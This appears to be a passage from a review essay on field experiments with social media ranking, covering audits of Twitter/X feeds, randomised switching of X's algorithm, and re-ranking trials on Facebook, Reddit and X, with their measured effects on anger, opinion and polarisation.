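The same approach would work for summaries: researchers could write several ten-word summaries of a document, each keeping a different fact, and measure which one each version of the model assigns the highest probability. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* lists how salience emerges during training as a question for future work. No published study appears to have compared model versions this way for either feeds or summaries.

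## Field experiments on social media feeds

Audits of language models show how those models would choose posts if a platform used them. On existing feeds, researchers can compare the ranked feed with a chronological one to see what engagement ranking favours. They can also change the feeds of randomly chosen users and check whether the effects on those users persist after the changed ranking ends.

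### What Twitter's ranking favoured

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

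This baseline accounts for people's own choices. If someone follows angry commentators, both lists will contain angry tweets, so any difference between the lists must come from what the algorithm added or moved up. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
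| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers might misjudge a tweet because of their own politics, so the researchers also had GPT-4 rate the tweets' emotions, partisanship and hostility. Its ratings led to similar conclusions. One of the five main predictions, that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, failed. The researchers had expected this because platforms want users to come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

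Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted to see.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by those stated preferences to test the effect of a different objective. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the new feed kept the top ten of about 20. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

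Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reinforce people's existing views. This side effect may have occurred partly because the pool of tweets was small. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, and the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The effect also depended on how the researchers broke ties. When they put less hostile tweets first among those with equal scores, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

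Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that Twitter also favoured like-minded accounts. For 51 far-left participants, it made the far-left accounts they followed 21.8 per cent more visible (95 per cent interval: 5.0 to 42.6). This is compatible with the first audit, because a tweet can come from the reader's own side and attack the other side.

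Milli and colleagues measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so they could not tell whether those feelings lasted. Their baseline may also hide part of the algorithm's influence, because a ranked feed can affect whom people follow.

### People like one kind of post and argue with another

Engagement combines several actions, which can reflect different motives. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined the feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, drawn from a psychological theory of 19 values. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed.

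X's algorithm most strongly favoured posts expressing what the theory calls conservation, which covers tradition, security and following rules. This is not the same as political conservatism. The algorithm also mildly favoured posts expressing openness to change. Posts about caring for others or protecting nature were less likely to appear, as were posts about personal success and power.

Epstein and colleagues compared these results with participants' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with those expressed by the accounts they followed and −0.15 with those the algorithm favoured. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. The misalignment is therefore clearer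 for Democrats than for users in general.

The same comparison for individual actions suggests a reason.

| Participant's action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what fitted their values, but some of their replies may have been arguments. Although replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these actions, Twitter's published ranking code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A person who argues with a post could therefore see more posts like it, reply to those too, and then see even more.

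The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled actions by 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the figures in the last row are based on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the loop causally.

According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude within about a month. The article includes no data for that figure. If it is right, much of the bias toward ragebait was in the ranking formula and went away when engineers changed the formula, so it would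 not count as an imprint.

Epstein's team has built a browser extension that ranks posts by users' stated values instead. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warns that such feeds could merely echo personal tastes, which is close to the side effect Milli and colleagues found.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a ranked feed's effects can last. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. The researchers surveyed US users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them again. A total of 4,965 people completed both surveys, and 85 per cent said they had used the assigned feed always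 or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one testing the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and the other testing the effect of switching it off for people who had. The table shows the results as percentages.

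| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
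| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also made people more critical of the investigations into Trump and of Zelensky. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers much like those of people who had used it all along, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed differed.

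A small sample probably doesn't explain why switching off had no detectable effect, because that experiment had about three times as many people as the other. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off moved it 0.02 in the same direction, and the reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the change would have been −0.12, well outside that interval.

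Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). The effects on opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### What remained in the follow lists

The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists. People who switched away from it kept following much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on it.

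The increase from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent amounts to only about ten people, since each group had fewer than 300 members with usable lists. A second measure supports this finding. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the posts they would see in both feeds, whichever one they were using. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

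The lasting effect came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, which put extra conservative posts in their chronological feeds. A bias in the ranking model's weights can't explain those posts, because a chronological feed doesn't use a model's predictions to order posts. The experiment doesn't show whether training also left a lasting bias in the weights of X's ranker.

The newly followed accounts may not fully explain why the change in opinion lasted, because an opinion can also last if nothing later changes it. Gauthier and colleagues did not test how much of the change depended on those accounts.

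The experiments also did not switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back to a chronological one. *Nature*'s press release, *Social sciences* (2026), nevertheless says that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. That conclusion combines results from two groups. People new to the ranked feed changed their views, and people who had used it for longer kept theirs when they left it. The conclusion is reasonable only if the ranked feed had earlier affected the second group as it affected the first.

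### The people who started without the algorithm

The two groups had chosen their original feeds, so they could differ in ways that affect how they respond. The ranked feed was the default, and people had to opt out of it to use the chronological one. Those who had switched were slightly older, more likely to be white and more likely to have a college education (63 per cent, compared with 56 per cent). They also used X more often and relied on it more for serious news.

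This self-selection matters when comparing the two experiments, but it does not undermine either one alone, because people within each group were randomly assigned to switch feeds or not. Perhaps people who choose a chronological feed are easier to influence with a ranked one, and switching the algorithm off had no effect on the others because it had never influenced them.

Gauthier and colleagues checked in two ways whether recorded differences between the groups explained the results. They reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results held. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. People who resembled chronological users but had started on the ranked feed did not respond as actual chronological users did. Recorded differences are therefore an unlikely explanation, but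 the checks can't rule out unrecorded ones, such as a stronger desire for control.

Twitter introduced the ranked feed in 2016, so many people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used it before. If its effects never faded, that earlier use should already have changed their opinions and follow lists, leaving less for the experiment to change. The effects may fade but take longer than seven weeks to do so, or the 2023 algorithm may have promoted different content from earlier versions.

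### Engagement ranking or other choices by X

The experiment tested X's ranked feed as a whole. Besides having a different objective from the chronological feed, the ranked feed included posts from accounts that people didn't follow and left out many posts from accounts they did.

Some of the differences are what engagement ranking should produce. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52 per cent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 42 per cent in the chronological feed. Political activists' share was also higher in the ranked feed, at 27 per cent compared with 22 per cent, while news organisations' share was lower, at 11 per cent compared with 27 per cent.

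The cause of the political tilt is harder to identify. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. A ranker trained only on engagement would produce this tilt if conservative posts attracted more engagement. Epstein and colleagues' data from a year later fit that explanation, because the values expressed in the most popular posts were closer to those of Republican users than to those of Democratic users.

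X could also have chosen to favour some accounts or topics. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter more than six months before the experiment. But they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before the purchase. The tilt therefore did not begin with Musk, but this does not show that engagement caused it. To test whether it did, researchers would need to vary the ranking objective while keeping the available posts and X's other rules fixed.

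### How a lasting effect can look like no effect

The results on X may explain some earlier findings from Meta. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

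Suppose a ranked feed raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points. The table shows what each experiment would find under three assumptions.

| Effect of ranking | Result of switching it on | Result of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Present only while the ranking runs | +5 | −5 |
| Lasts after the ranking stops | +5 | 0 |

An experiment that only switches the algorithm off cannot distinguish an algorithm that has no effect from one whose effect lasts after it is switched off. An effect that mostly lasts is also hard to detect. If the algorithm had raised support for a policy by 5 points and four-fifths of that increase lasted through the study, switching it off would lower support by only 1 point. With support at about 40 per cent, detecting that change reliably would take nearly 38,000 people in each group.

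Nobody has shown that this happened at Meta, whose platforms differ from X in content and in how people connect. The X data also support the explanation only for opinions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm on didn't change affective polarisation on X, so those data give no reason to suspect that Meta's null results hid a lasting effect on polarisation.

Meta and its academic partners also tried showing fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, and no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes had no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes either. Follow lists are a less convincing explanation for the result on like-minded sources. That experiment directly reduced the visibility of those sources, so following them would no longer have guaranteed seeing their posts.

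Experiments in which people leave a platform give some indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced polarisation. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, but the result missed the preregistered threshold for significance. The support is indirect because leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts.

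All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users. If ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people on the chronological feed see those posts too, so comparing the two groups does not measure that effect.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Other researchers have kept the platform's ranked feed and changed the position of particular posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Their preprint, *Social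 Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

After three days with no changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

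The day after the trial, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals that come within 0.2 degrees of zero. Surprisingly, a 23 per cent increase had about as large an effect as a 91 per cent reduction. The inserted posts may have been unusually provocative, or the similarity may be due to chance.

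At least part of ranking's effect on feelings towards the other party seems to depend on continued exposure rather than persisting without it. Most participants in the trial had probably been seeing hostile posts in their ranked feeds for some time, yet a week with few of them was enough to warm their feelings. The trial also suggests why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation. Switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content at once, whereas this trial targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility.

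In short surveys within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. The survey after the trial showed no significant change in emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that these effects were probably short-lived. But the surveys in the feed measured how angry people felt at that moment, while the later one measured how often they had felt various emotions over the past week. The researchers did not follow participants for longer, so it is also unknown whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond a day.

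### Six months with five different rankers

Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which ran for six months from September 2024. They chose two of the alternatives themselves and selected the other three through a competition. The last column gives the change in an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

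| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
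| Add News | Inserted posts from credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation. The average reduction across the rankers was 0.027 standard deviations (rounded to 0.03 in the abstract). The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier trial, but that figure covers only feelings towards the other party, so the two are not directly comparable.

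The reduction is very small but statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It was one of ten main outcomes that the researchers registered in advance, three of which showed significant effects. The extension did not significantly change well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. It worked only on desktop computers, so participants would still have seen the usual ranking on their phones, which probably weakened the effects.

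The alternative rankers reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. Ranking by something other than predicted engagement therefore does not necessarily reduce use, even though the platforms presumably tuned their own rankers to keep people there. The extension measured only desktop use, so some of the extra time on X could have shifted from phones.

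People whose feeds used the new rankers also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this, with declines of 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. Add News, which had the largest decline, was also among the best rankers at reducing polarisation. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have replaced ones that people valued.

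Both re-ranking trials reordered or replaced posts after the platforms' models had selected them, so neither removed the engagement objective from those models. Stray and colleagues ran their last survey in January 2025, while the new rankers were still active. They argue that six months is long enough for users to adjust, and that the reduction would continue as long as a platform kept the new ranking.
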